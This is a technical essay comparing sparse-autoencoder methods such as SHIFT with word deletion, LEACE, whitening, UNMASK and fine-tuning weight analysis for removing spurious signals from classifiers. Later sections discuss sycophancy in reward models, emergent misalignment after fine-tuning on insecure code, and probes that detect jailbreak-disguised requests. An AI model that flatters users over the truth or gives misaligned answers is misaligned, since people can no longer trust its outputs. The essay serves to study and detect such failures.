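$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbf{e}(t_k) + c \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\omega(t_k) + c, \qquad \omega(t) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}(t).$$

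Each word has a fixed score, and the probe averages the scores. Word order and context have no effect, so telling professors from nurses requires little more than a weighted list of words.

### A test that a word detector can pass

The critics conclude that the biographies are a poor test, but explicitly don't conclude that SHIFT is a poor method. A dictionary whose features respond only to particular words, and represent nothing more abstract, would have features for "she" and "his". A person would reject those features, and the probe would improve. Such a dictionary would probably pass the test, and so would one that captured abstract concepts. A pass is therefore very weak evidence about which kind of dictionary we have, though a failure would have been much more informative.

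The critics reran only the Pythia experiment, but they expect the same problem with Gemma-2-2B because the biographies are the same. That seems likely, though the size of the effect could differ.

Marks accepts much of this. He says that the success of word deletion shows the task was easier than expected, and that he is now less confident SHIFT will work on more complicated spurious signals. He still maintains the conceptual argument that interpretability might help where almost nothing else could, when something about the problem prevents people from collecting data that separates the spurious signal from the intended one. He is impressed that SHIFT removed a known signal in the biography task without labels that isolate it. The only other technique he knows of that works under these conditions is the concept bottleneck. He isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering the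 signal in the first place.

But word deletion also works under these conditions, since it uses no gender labels. On this task, it competes with SHIFT at what Marks considers the main achievement. His argument is stronger for signals that no one can translate into a list of words, such as the difference between what is true and what a person would believe, but the biographies provide almost no evidence about those signals.

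A commenter also asked Marks whether the problem will arise in practice, given that researchers could put as much effort into creating disambiguating data as into interpretability. Researchers could clearly create such data for gender, but they might not be able to for measurement tampering.

### What word deletion takes for granted

To delete the right words, someone has to suspect that gender is the problem and know which words express it. SHIFT's list of features revealed gender without anyone naming it beforehand. Deleting words can therefore replace the ablation, but it can't identify gender as the problem.

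However, other word-level methods can give an investigator a suspicion to test. Sorting the vocabulary by the score $\omega(t)$ would probably put "she" and "he" near opposite ends of the list. The ranking describes a new classifier trained on embeddings, but the investigator can then test the existing one directly by swapping the words, which needs no new labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and exchanged the other gendered words for their opposites. This changed 12.2% of the predictions of a classifier that used averaged word embeddings, and 4.6% of those of their neural network.

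Automated searches can go beyond single words. *UNMASK* describes one that looks for surface properties associated with the labels, including length and formatting. In RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between answers, it found known biases without hints about what to look for. In one of the six subsets, nine of the ten strongest properties were not words. In another, none of 95 candidates was significant, which could mean that the subset had no surface signal or that the search's rules could not express it. A dictionary would be most useful if the rules were too limited.

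### Checks for a new result

The biography experiment suggests comparisons for testing any future claim that a dictionary helped repair a classifier. The methods need different information, so what a match with SHIFT means depends on which method matches it.

| Check | What it requires | What a match with SHIFT would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the obvious words and retrain | Someone who can name the signal and its words | A short word list carries the signal, so the task can't show that the dictionary captures anything more abstract |
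| Train on embeddings alone, with and without those words | The same word list for the second version | The task needs no context, so dictionaries for later layers are unnecessary |
| Erase the spurious signal using labels for it | Labeled data in which the two signals come apart | The dictionary has replaced those labels, which is valuable only where they are hard to get |
| Whiten the activations before training | Nothing extra | The probe preferred the spurious signal because of its scale, and rescaling is enough |
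| Repeat SHIFT with random directions | A second, deliberately poor dictionary | The directions that the autoencoder learned contributed little |

A match in the third row is a success for SHIFT, because SHIFT would have done as well with less information. In the other rows, a match removes a reason for using the dictionary.

### Erasure when labels exist

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard supervised method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). They prove that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if every class of that concept has the same average activation. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, such as gender here, it removes a single direction.

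On biographies represented by BERT, an older language model, LEACE reduced the typical gender gap across occupations from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. SHIFT's retraining had no such effect on Pythia, although the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

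He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, help to explain the rebound. Equal averages for women and men overall do not imply equal averages within each profession, so a refitted classifier may still find gender there. They prove that no method can equalize both while preserving a linear profession signal, if gender and profession are associated. For two professions, the argument is short. Suppose women and men have the same average activation within each profession, $\mathbf{m}_N$ for nurses and $\mathbf{m}_P$ for professors. If nurses make up a share $\pi_F$ of the women and $\pi_M$ of the men, the overall averages for women and men differ by

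$$(\pi_F - \pi_M)(\mathbf{m}_N - \mathbf{m}_P).$$

When the shares differ, this can be zero only if $\mathbf{m}_N = \mathbf{m}_P$, and then no linear probe can use the activations to tell the professions apart.

The ambiguous set is the extreme case, with $\pi_F = 1$ and $\pi_M = 0$, so an eraser fitted there deletes profession along with gender. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the condition that erasure must not change the activations' covariance with the intended label. On biographies of professors and other people, this gave better accuracy than LEACE when profession and gender were strongly correlated. On the ambiguous set, however, the two labels are identical, so the method would have to both remove and preserve the same covariance.

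A supervised baseline therefore needs gender labels from elsewhere. An investigator could fit LEACE to biographies from other occupations, chosen so that gender and occupation are independent, then apply it to the professors and nurses. Holstege and colleagues prove that if the probe is then retrained without a penalty on its weights, all linear erasers that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, so the choice of eraser matters little.

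### Whitening the activations

Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. It requires no labels and no knowledge of the spurious signal. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why it can help. Training usually penalizes large weights, and a direction with a large variance needs only a small weight to affect the score. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the probe's weight after rescaling, the penalty on the original probe is proportional to

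$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The probe therefore needs only a small weight to use a high-variance direction. If gender varies more in the activations than profession does, the probe will rely more on gender even when both predict the labels equally well. Whitening sets every $\lambda_k$ to 1 and removes this effect.

Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds, the bird images with misleading backgrounds. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the spurious signal is a negation word. Whitening helps only if the spurious signal has high variance, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not.

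Both datasets contain some examples on which the two signals disagree, and the ambiguous biographies do not. A theorem in the same paper indicates how much this matters. It covers a simplified case in which the intended and spurious signals are equally noisy. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\rho$ the correlation between the two underlying labels, the spurious signal's weight in the score, relative to the intended signal's, approaches

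$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1 - \rho^2 + \sigma^2}$$

after whitening. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, this is 2% when $\rho = 0.8$ but 33% when $\rho = 0.99$. The theorem excludes $\rho = 1$, but there the two signals are interchangeable, so the probe has no reason to prefer either and the ratio is 1. Whitening would turn a probe dominated by gender into one that uses gender and profession equally, which is far from what SHIFT achieved. For whitening to match SHIFT on a perfectly ambiguous set, the intended signal would have to be much less noisy than the spurious one.

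### Random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained ones. A dictionary that learned very little can therefore still produce a readable list and a successful edit. Running the whole procedure with a random dictionary would test whether the trained one was needed, but ablating random features from the trained one would not.

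Other methods can also find readable directions without a sparse autoencoder. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a standard matrix decomposition to get them from the weights of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. A language model rated 4,096 of these directions for their relation to backgrounds or locations, and the method removed those that scored at least 3 out of 5 to make a Waterbirds classifier more robust. Someone had to name backgrounds in advance, but the method is another useful comparison because it needed no dictionary training.

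### A task that would test the method

A better test needs a spurious signal that depends on how words relate to each other. One candidate is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth. The critics suggested looking for it in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They had not seen anyone use sparse autoencoders to separate sycophancy from correctness in reward models.

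Existing tests of sycophancy often have the same weakness as the biographies, which is that anyone who noticed the cue could delete it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests whether reward models exploit a spurious prefix.

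The following design would avoid this. A user asks a question and proposes one of two answers, such as 12 or 15, and the response gives one of them in fixed wording. In the training data, every preferred response is correct and agrees with the user, and every rejected one is wrong and disagrees. The balanced set adds correct responses that disagree and wrong ones that agree.

No weighted list of words can detect agreement here. Let $a$ be the score for "12" and $b$ the score for "15". If 12 appears in both the user's message and the response, the two words contribute $2a$. If 15 appears in both, they contribute $2b$. If the numbers differ, they contribute $a + b$, which is halfway between $2a$ and $2b$, so no threshold can put both kinds of agreement on one side and disagreement on the other. Deleting the numbers would also remove the evidence of correctness. To separate agreement from correctness,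 a method would have to use something the model computes from context.

The investigators would first need to confirm on the balanced set that the trained classifier relies on agreement, since otherwise there is nothing to repair. The people who judge the features should not see that set or know what the spurious signal is. They should also receive lists from classifiers that don't rely on a spurious signal, so that rejecting every feature would count as a mistake.

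Researchers have since applied related methods to reward models, but with easier targets. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to reduce biases toward formatting and style, which are often visible on the surface of a text. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers sycophancy, but it trains chosen dimensions of an autoencoder-like network to represent attributes its designers have already named, so no one has to read an unlabeled list and recognize a problem that hadn't been pointed out.

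## Other ways to get the list, and when a dictionary is the better source

Deleting a few words repaired the biography classifier about as well as SHIFT did. A dictionary could still be worth the effort on tasks where nobody knows which words to delete. But other methods can also list what a classifier may have learned, and several of them need fewer resources.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders have given disappointing results on tasks that start from a known concept and encouraging results on tasks that look for unknown ones. In the first kind of task, a researcher picks a concept, such as "mentions dogs", and uses the dictionary to detect it in a text or make a model express it. In the second, the researcher has a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and uses the dictionary to find candidate answers. A concept counts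 as unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, however familiar it is. For example, everyone understands surprise, but few would have known that it predicts clicks.

A feature also has to be more reliable for detecting a concept than for suggesting an idea to test. Even an unreliable feature can suggest a good idea, and the researcher can then test that idea by labeling texts for the concept directly, without using the feature again.

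SHIFT uses a dictionary first to discover concepts by building the list, and then to act on the concepts the reader has just named by ablating the same imperfect features. Evidence that dictionaries are good at discovery therefore supports only the first step.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison on detection, using 113 classification tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. For each task, they ranked the features of a Gemma-2-9B dictionary by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

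To simulate choosing a method without seeing the test data, they picked the best method for each task on validation data, once with dictionary probes among the options and once without. They picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average test performance. The probes did not help on average when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy.

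Some apparent advantages of dictionary probes came from comparing them with weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all tokens instead of its value on the last token, dictionary probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. When they let the baselines learn how to combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a later post about the project, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

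*AxBench* (2025) covers detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a given concept. As Peng and colleagues summarize the results, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, detected 500 concepts better than a dictionary did. For steering, prompting and fine-tuning did better than a dictionary. Peng and colleagues suggest that the dictionary did worse because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and because developers have already trained language models to follow instructions such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge".

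Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this result. Earlier work used feature labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these features came close to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the originals fixed, but it still fell short of prompting. Random features with their public labels did about as poorly as before, so at least part of the earlier failure came from the choice of features and labels.

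Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes could recognize harmful requests, including requests disguised by "jailbreak" prompts of a kind absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new kinds of request. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new requests, although the team had expected them to generalize better because they would have less opportunity to pick up minor spurious signals. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Citing this and similar results from other groups, the team decided to do less basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as one tool among many.

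These results count less against SHIFT because it doesn't replace the activations with a reconstruction or train a new probe on a handful of features. Information missing from the dictionary still reaches the classifier through the SAE error, although the person reading the list can't judge that information.

### Bad labels and final periods

Both teams also found features useful in a way their main experiments did not measure. Smith and colleagues were training probes to separate harmful requests in the HarmBench dataset from harmless ones in the Alpaca dataset. One of the features that best separated the two appeared to detect question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the HarmBench examples were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the experiment, which also helped the linear probes that ended up performing best.

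Kantamneni and colleagues report two similar cases. In one, a feature separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period, and the human texts in a space.

The other case concerns CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority verdict more often than a probe on 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression. This is probably because a probe with many weights learns to reproduce errors in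 its training labels, while a single feature, learned without the labels, has little capacity to do so.

Ordinary probes could reveal both problems too. Logistic regression marked the mislabeled CoLA sentences as ungrammatical. For the other dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

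Anyone with a linear probe can do the same without a dictionary. But Kantamneni and colleagues ran this check after they had learned from a feature what to look for. Their check shows that a probe can expose the problem, but someone using only probes might not have noticed it. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the missing questions with linear probes alone, unless they had also read through the data.

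A dictionary is also more useful than a probe when a classifier uses several signals. A probe produces one score, so its top-scoring tokens mostly reflect the strongest signal. A dictionary splits the score into separate contributions, so a weaker signal gets its own entry. This helps only if the descriptions are accurate, and they may not be. In a task about places in Italy, the best feature had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

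### Generating hypotheses from labeled text

The best evidence for discovery comes from social science. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that takes a set of texts with an outcome for each and returns concepts that predict the outcome.

The method starts from text embeddings made by another model, which turns each whole text into a vector of 1,536 numbers. A TopK autoencoder learns a dictionary of roughly a thousand features from these vectors, without seeing the outcomes. A lasso regression then predicts the outcome from the feature activations. Movva and colleagues adjust the penalty until the number of remaining features exactly matches the number of hypotheses they want, usually 20.

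Next, a language model receives ten texts that strongly activate a feature and ten that activate it weakly, and generates a concept that separates them. This step is repeated three times, a second model tests each version on 200 more texts, and the most accurate one is kept. Finally, the second model marks which texts in a held-out set contain each concept. A regression on these marks, without the features, shows which concepts still predict the outcome when all 20 are included.

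Movva and colleagues also prove a link between a feature and its description. Let $Z$ record whether the feature is active on a text and $\hat{Z}$ whether the text contains the described concept. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, the separation score $S(Z)$ is the absolute difference between the average outcome with and without the feature, and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same for the concept. Then

$$S(\hat{Z}) \;\geq\; S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0]\}} .$$

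Recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.30, recall and precision are both 0.9, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 90% of texts. The concept's score must be at least 0.19. In practice this guarantee is weak, because most of the significant concepts in the headline data score between 0.09 and 0.16. For a feature in that range, with the same recall and precision, the guaranteed minimum would be at most 0.05. The test on held-back texts is therefore stronger evidence.

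In that test, HypotheSAEs produced nearly twice as many significant hypotheses as any other method tested. Of the others, BERTopic groups texts by topic. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labeled examples to generate hypotheses.

| Significant hypotheses out of 20 | News headlines (clicks) | Restaurant reviews (stars) | Speeches in Congress (party) | Total out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
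|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

The count rewards variety, which favors a method that chooses its features jointly, but someone looking for an unsuspected signal also needs variety. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. It could also use all 114,000 speeches in the training set, because it needs a language model only to write the descriptions. The two more expensive methods run a language model on every training example, so Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000. *Towards data-centric interpretability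 with sparse autoencoders* also argues that dictionaries supply many hypotheses, while methods that use only language models are hard to scale.

Having many features to test also produces false leads. If 1,000 irrelevant features were tested at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would look significant by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends combining this kind of search with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once.

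This is good evidence that a dictionary can suggest concepts nobody specified, although it comes from largely the same researchers who argue that dictionaries are for discovery. It is weaker evidence that a dictionary can help diagnose a classifier. Like CircuitLasso, HypotheSAEs explains the labels and not a classifier's use of them, so on the ambiguous biographies it would confirm "is a woman" and "is a nurse" equally. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can hold chosen variables fixed while they look for others. That doesn't help here, because holding gender fixed in the ambiguous set also fixes profession and leaves nothing to predict.

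### Surface patterns written as programs

*UNMASK* uses a language model to propose surface patterns, then checks whether a particular classifier relies on them. The language model reads batches of training texts without labels and writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for a negation word in the second sentence. A second model checks the code against the pattern's description and sends faulty code back for repair.

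Two checks follow. The first is statistical. A pattern must be associated with a label in one part of the training data and again in another, after a correction for the number of patterns tested. The second concerns the classifier. If pattern $b$ goes with label $y_k$, the method looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and calculates how often the classifier predicts $y_k$ anyway:

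$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid b(x) = 1,\; y \neq y_k).$$

The method drops the pattern if this rate is no higher than for texts without the pattern. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model confirms that the meaning is unchanged. The method counts the pattern as used if the classifier's probability for $y_k$ then falls significantly and by more than a minimum amount. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

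On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, the search found ten patterns, including known weaknesses of the dataset such as word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second. The rewrites confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, but neither model relied on it. A list based only on correlations would have ranked this pattern highly for both models.

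On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the search again found ten patterns, and the rewrites confirmed them all. Six of the patterns contained words for identity groups, and together they recovered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. The two missing groups were "male" and "female", so the search might not have found gender in the biographies, even though gender seems easy to find there. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults and none of the eight groups.

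The confirmed patterns also helped repair the classifier. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by nine of them raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work with hand-labeled groups. With another retraining method, though, the single-word search did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

Two datasets of film reviews show how the rewrites can mislead. The search found words strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, but rewriting the reviews without them barely changed BERT's predictions. *UNMASK* treats this as the right outcome, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so they presumably replaced a word like "wonderful" with other praise. BERT could rely heavily on "wonderful" and still make the same prediction from the replacement.

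The method has two limitations for the problem SHIFT addresses. First, a short program must be able to test the pattern, which excludes topic, style and most questions of meaning. Second, comparing prediction rates requires texts where the pattern and the label disagree. For a pattern that identified women reliably, the ambiguous set contains no such texts, and the balanced groups for retraining would be empty too. An investigator could skip the comparison and use only the rewrites, which need no new labels. A current language model shown the ambiguous biographies would very likely notice that every professor is a man, so for this task its proposal and a few rewrites might have raised the suspicion about gender without a dictionary.

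### Reading the weight change from fine-tuning

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the spurious signal in the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, which requires neither a dictionary nor a guess at what the signal is. One of its datasets is a set of programming answers containing deliberate security flaws. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns to write insecure code, but it also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The paper attributes this to every answer combining the task of writing insecure code with the persona of someone with malicious intent, which training doesn't separate.

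LoRA adds an update $\Delta W$ to each of many weight matrices. A singular value decomposition writes such an update as a sum of simple parts,

$$\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, \mathbf{u}_j \mathbf{v}_j^{\top},$$

where part $j$ responds to the input direction $\mathbf{v}_j$, writes to the output direction $\mathbf{u}_j$, and has strength $\sigma_j$. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take the strongest part of each update as the spurious signal. They reason that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, so its effects accumulate. The task consists of many different skills, such as writing several kinds of security flaw, and spreads its effect over many directions.

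Their theorem makes this precise. Let $\bar{\alpha}$ be the average strength of the persona's push, $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ the size of the task's average push, and $r_T$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. If $\mathbf{u}_S$ and $\mathbf{v}_S$ are the persona's true directions, then for a large dataset, approximately,

$$|\mathbf{u}_1\cdot\mathbf{u}_S|\;|\mathbf{v}_1\cdot\mathbf{v}_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar{\alpha}\sqrt{r_T}} .$$

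A value of 1 is a perfect match. If the task's push is a fifth as strong as the persona's and spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. The theorem assumes that the spurious signal is much stronger than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify this by arguing that the pretrained model predicts the persona less well than the task.

To remove the signal, they discard the first update and fine-tune again, this time subtracting from each gradient $\mathbf{g}$ its component along the identified part:

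$$\mathbf{g} \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{g} - \langle \mathbf{g},\, \mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}\rangle\, \mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}.$$

The model keeps what it already knew about malicious personas but can't easily learn to rely more on them. On a 32-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning produced 4.0% misaligned answers to general questions, not counting incoherent ones, and scored 93.9% on the insecure-code task. The new method produced 0.0% and scored 92.3%. An earlier method, which ablates labeled sparse autoencoder features during fine-tuning, produced 2.4% and scored 87.3%. This fits Peng and colleagues' view that dictionaries are not the best tool for acting on a known concept.

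The method also worked on more natural data, though less completely. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 without the method, and to 0.397 with it.

The drawback of using this method as a source of hypotheses is that it outputs a pair of unlabeled directions for each weight matrix. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions and using domain knowledge to decide whether they represent something spurious. Their experiments show that removing the directions reduces the known problem, but they don't show that someone unaware of the problem could have identified it from the directions. A dictionary could help, since an investigator could look for features whose directions are close to $\mathbf{u}_1$.

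In the biography task, which is simple, the only trained weights are the probe's own, and they form a single direction. In the two-signal model used earlier to explain retraining, with a profession signal of 1.5 and a gender signal of 2.0, the training examples initially push the probe along a mixture of 0.6 profession and 0.8 gender. Treating this mixture as the spurious signal and blocking it would stop the probe from learning, because the two classes have the same average in the remaining direction.

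### When the dictionary's list is better

The methods differ in what an investigator can learn from each entry on their list, and in whether they work when the intended and spurious signals always agree in the training set.

| Source | What an entry is | Use on a perfectly ambiguous set | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | A feature with its estimated effect on this classifier | Works | Signals without a readable feature |
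| A probe's top scores on general text | A word or passage | Works | Weaker signals behind the strongest one |
| HypotheSAEs (Movva and colleagues) | A concept that predicts the labels | Can't separate the two signals | Whether a classifier uses the concept |
| *UNMASK* | A surface pattern, with a test of whether the classifier uses it | Only the rewrites work | Topic, style and meaning |
| Weight change (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) | An unlabeled direction | Works if the task is varied and the spurious signal dominates | Signals weaker than the dominant one |

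The case for a dictionary is strongest when the classifier reads the activations of a model that already has one, when it may be using several signals at once, and when the signal isn't a matter of particular words or formatting. If no dictionary exists, it is easier to start by reading a probe's top scores or asking a language model what the classifier may have learned. The methods also work well together. For instance, a language model could use a feature's description to rewrite texts, then test the classifier on them without relying on the feature again.

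### Discovery or removal

*Sparse Feature Circuits* presents SHIFT as a way to remove spurious signals without identifying them in advance, which makes discovery central. But Marks later estimated, in the discussion of Smith and colleagues' post, that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the value comes from overseeing what a model computes when no available data isolate that computation. For example, someone may know that a classifier uses gender but have no labels that separate gender from profession.

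Smith and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are most promising for exploratory work, such as debugging unexplained failures. Another participant in the discussion compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which give a quick first impression of the data but leave things out and draw odd boundaries. This participant thought supervised methods would probably do better once there is a hypothesis to test, and was unsure whether dictionaries are even the best source of hypotheses, since some alternatives need no access to a model's internals.

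Marks knew of only one alternative to SHIFT for removing a spurious signal without such labels, the concept bottleneck. The weight-change method may now be another, since every example in the insecure-code data contains both the task and the persona, and the method needs no labels for either. However, it depends on the spurious signal being dominant.

The more basic objection is that a team could put the same effort into collecting disambiguating data. This is right for gender. It is weaker for Marks's example of truth and human belief, because people can't label the cases where they are wrong, but Marks also expects that a person couldn't tell those two features apart. His argument for removal therefore applies best to cases between these two, where people can't label the difficult examples but can still recognize a feature that shouldn't affect the answer.

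## What the dictionary can miss, and how to check

A person can reject a spurious feature only if it is on the list, and the list may omit concepts that the classifier uses. A concept may remain in the SAE error, or have no feature because it was rare in the SAE's training text. It may also be spread thinly across many features, or be partly captured by a feature for something more specific. Another training run might have found a concept that this one missed. These gaps become more serious if the investigator retrains the classifier after the ablation, because the new probe can use whatever the ablation left behind.

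### What retraining can do with a small remainder

In an invented example, a probe gives nurses higher scores than professors. On average, being a nurse adds 1.0 to a person's score and being a woman adds 2.0, so female professors score 1.0 higher than male nurses. Ablating the listed features removes 1.6 of the gender effect, and female professors then score 0.6 lower than male nurses. That is the right order, so the repair looks successful even though 0.4 of the gender effect remains.

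The remaining 0.4 is the gap between women and men in the leftover signal, multiplied by the weight the old probe gave that signal. The table compares two remainders with the same product. It uses the two-signal model from the discussion of retraining, with a profession signal of 1.5.

| Invented remainder | Noisy | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between women and men, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 4.0 |
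| Weight in the old probe | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Effect on the old probe's score | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share of the retrained probe's gap between nurses and professors | 1.7% | 64% |
| Retrained accuracy on female professors and male nurses | 92.8% | 24.2% |

The information left after the ablation separates women from men almost perfectly, but the old probe hardly used it because stronger signals already separated the classes. Once the ablation removes those signals, a retrained probe gives the remaining information a large weight and depends on gender again.

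The effect on the old probe's score is therefore a poor guide to what retraining will do. The retrained probe's own scores, which an investigator can compute from the ambiguous set, are more informative. It also makes sense to build and read a second list for the retrained probe. If the remainder lies in readable features that were below the first cut-off, the clean version should now be near the top. If it lies in the SAE error, the error's contribution to the gap will have grown.

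### Concepts left in the SAE error

Marks and colleagues report that the SAE error makes up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations for their Pythia dictionaries. Even 1% could contain a concept like gender, because a linear probe can separate women from men using a single direction. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so if the variance were equal in every direction, 1% of it would equal the variance of about five directions.

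SHIFT leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, along with any spurious signal it contains. People can't read this error as they would a feature, because it has no fixed direction and changes with every token. *Decoding Dark Matter* raises the same difficulty with using a large error as a sign that a text contains a rare concept, since the error does not distinguish one rare concept from another.

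Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector, and that larger dictionaries have high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. Much of the error is therefore systematic, and widening the dictionary may not be enough to capture what is missing.

### Concepts too rare to get a feature

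Training favors features that greatly reduce reconstruction loss. If a concept is present in a share $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation, a feature for it can reduce the average loss by at most roughly $pa^2$. When the number of features is limited, the dictionary is therefore likely to include common concepts instead of rare ones.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of this. They assume that activations really are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" directions, and rank these atoms by $p_i$, the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active. If the data also meet certain regularity conditions, a dictionary of $m$ features with close to the lowest possible loss recovers atom $i$ whenever

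$$p_i \;\geq\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the sum covers every atom ranked below $m$. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed by the theorem grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so doubling that number takes a dictionary four times as wide. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

These are frequencies in the autoencoder's training text, which can be very different from a classifier's data. A standard phrase in one hospital's reports might appear in half of a classifier's training examples and almost never on the web. A dictionary trained on web text could easily lack a feature for that phrase, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Words that indicate gender are very common, so SHIFT's success on biographies is little evidence about how it would handle rare signals.

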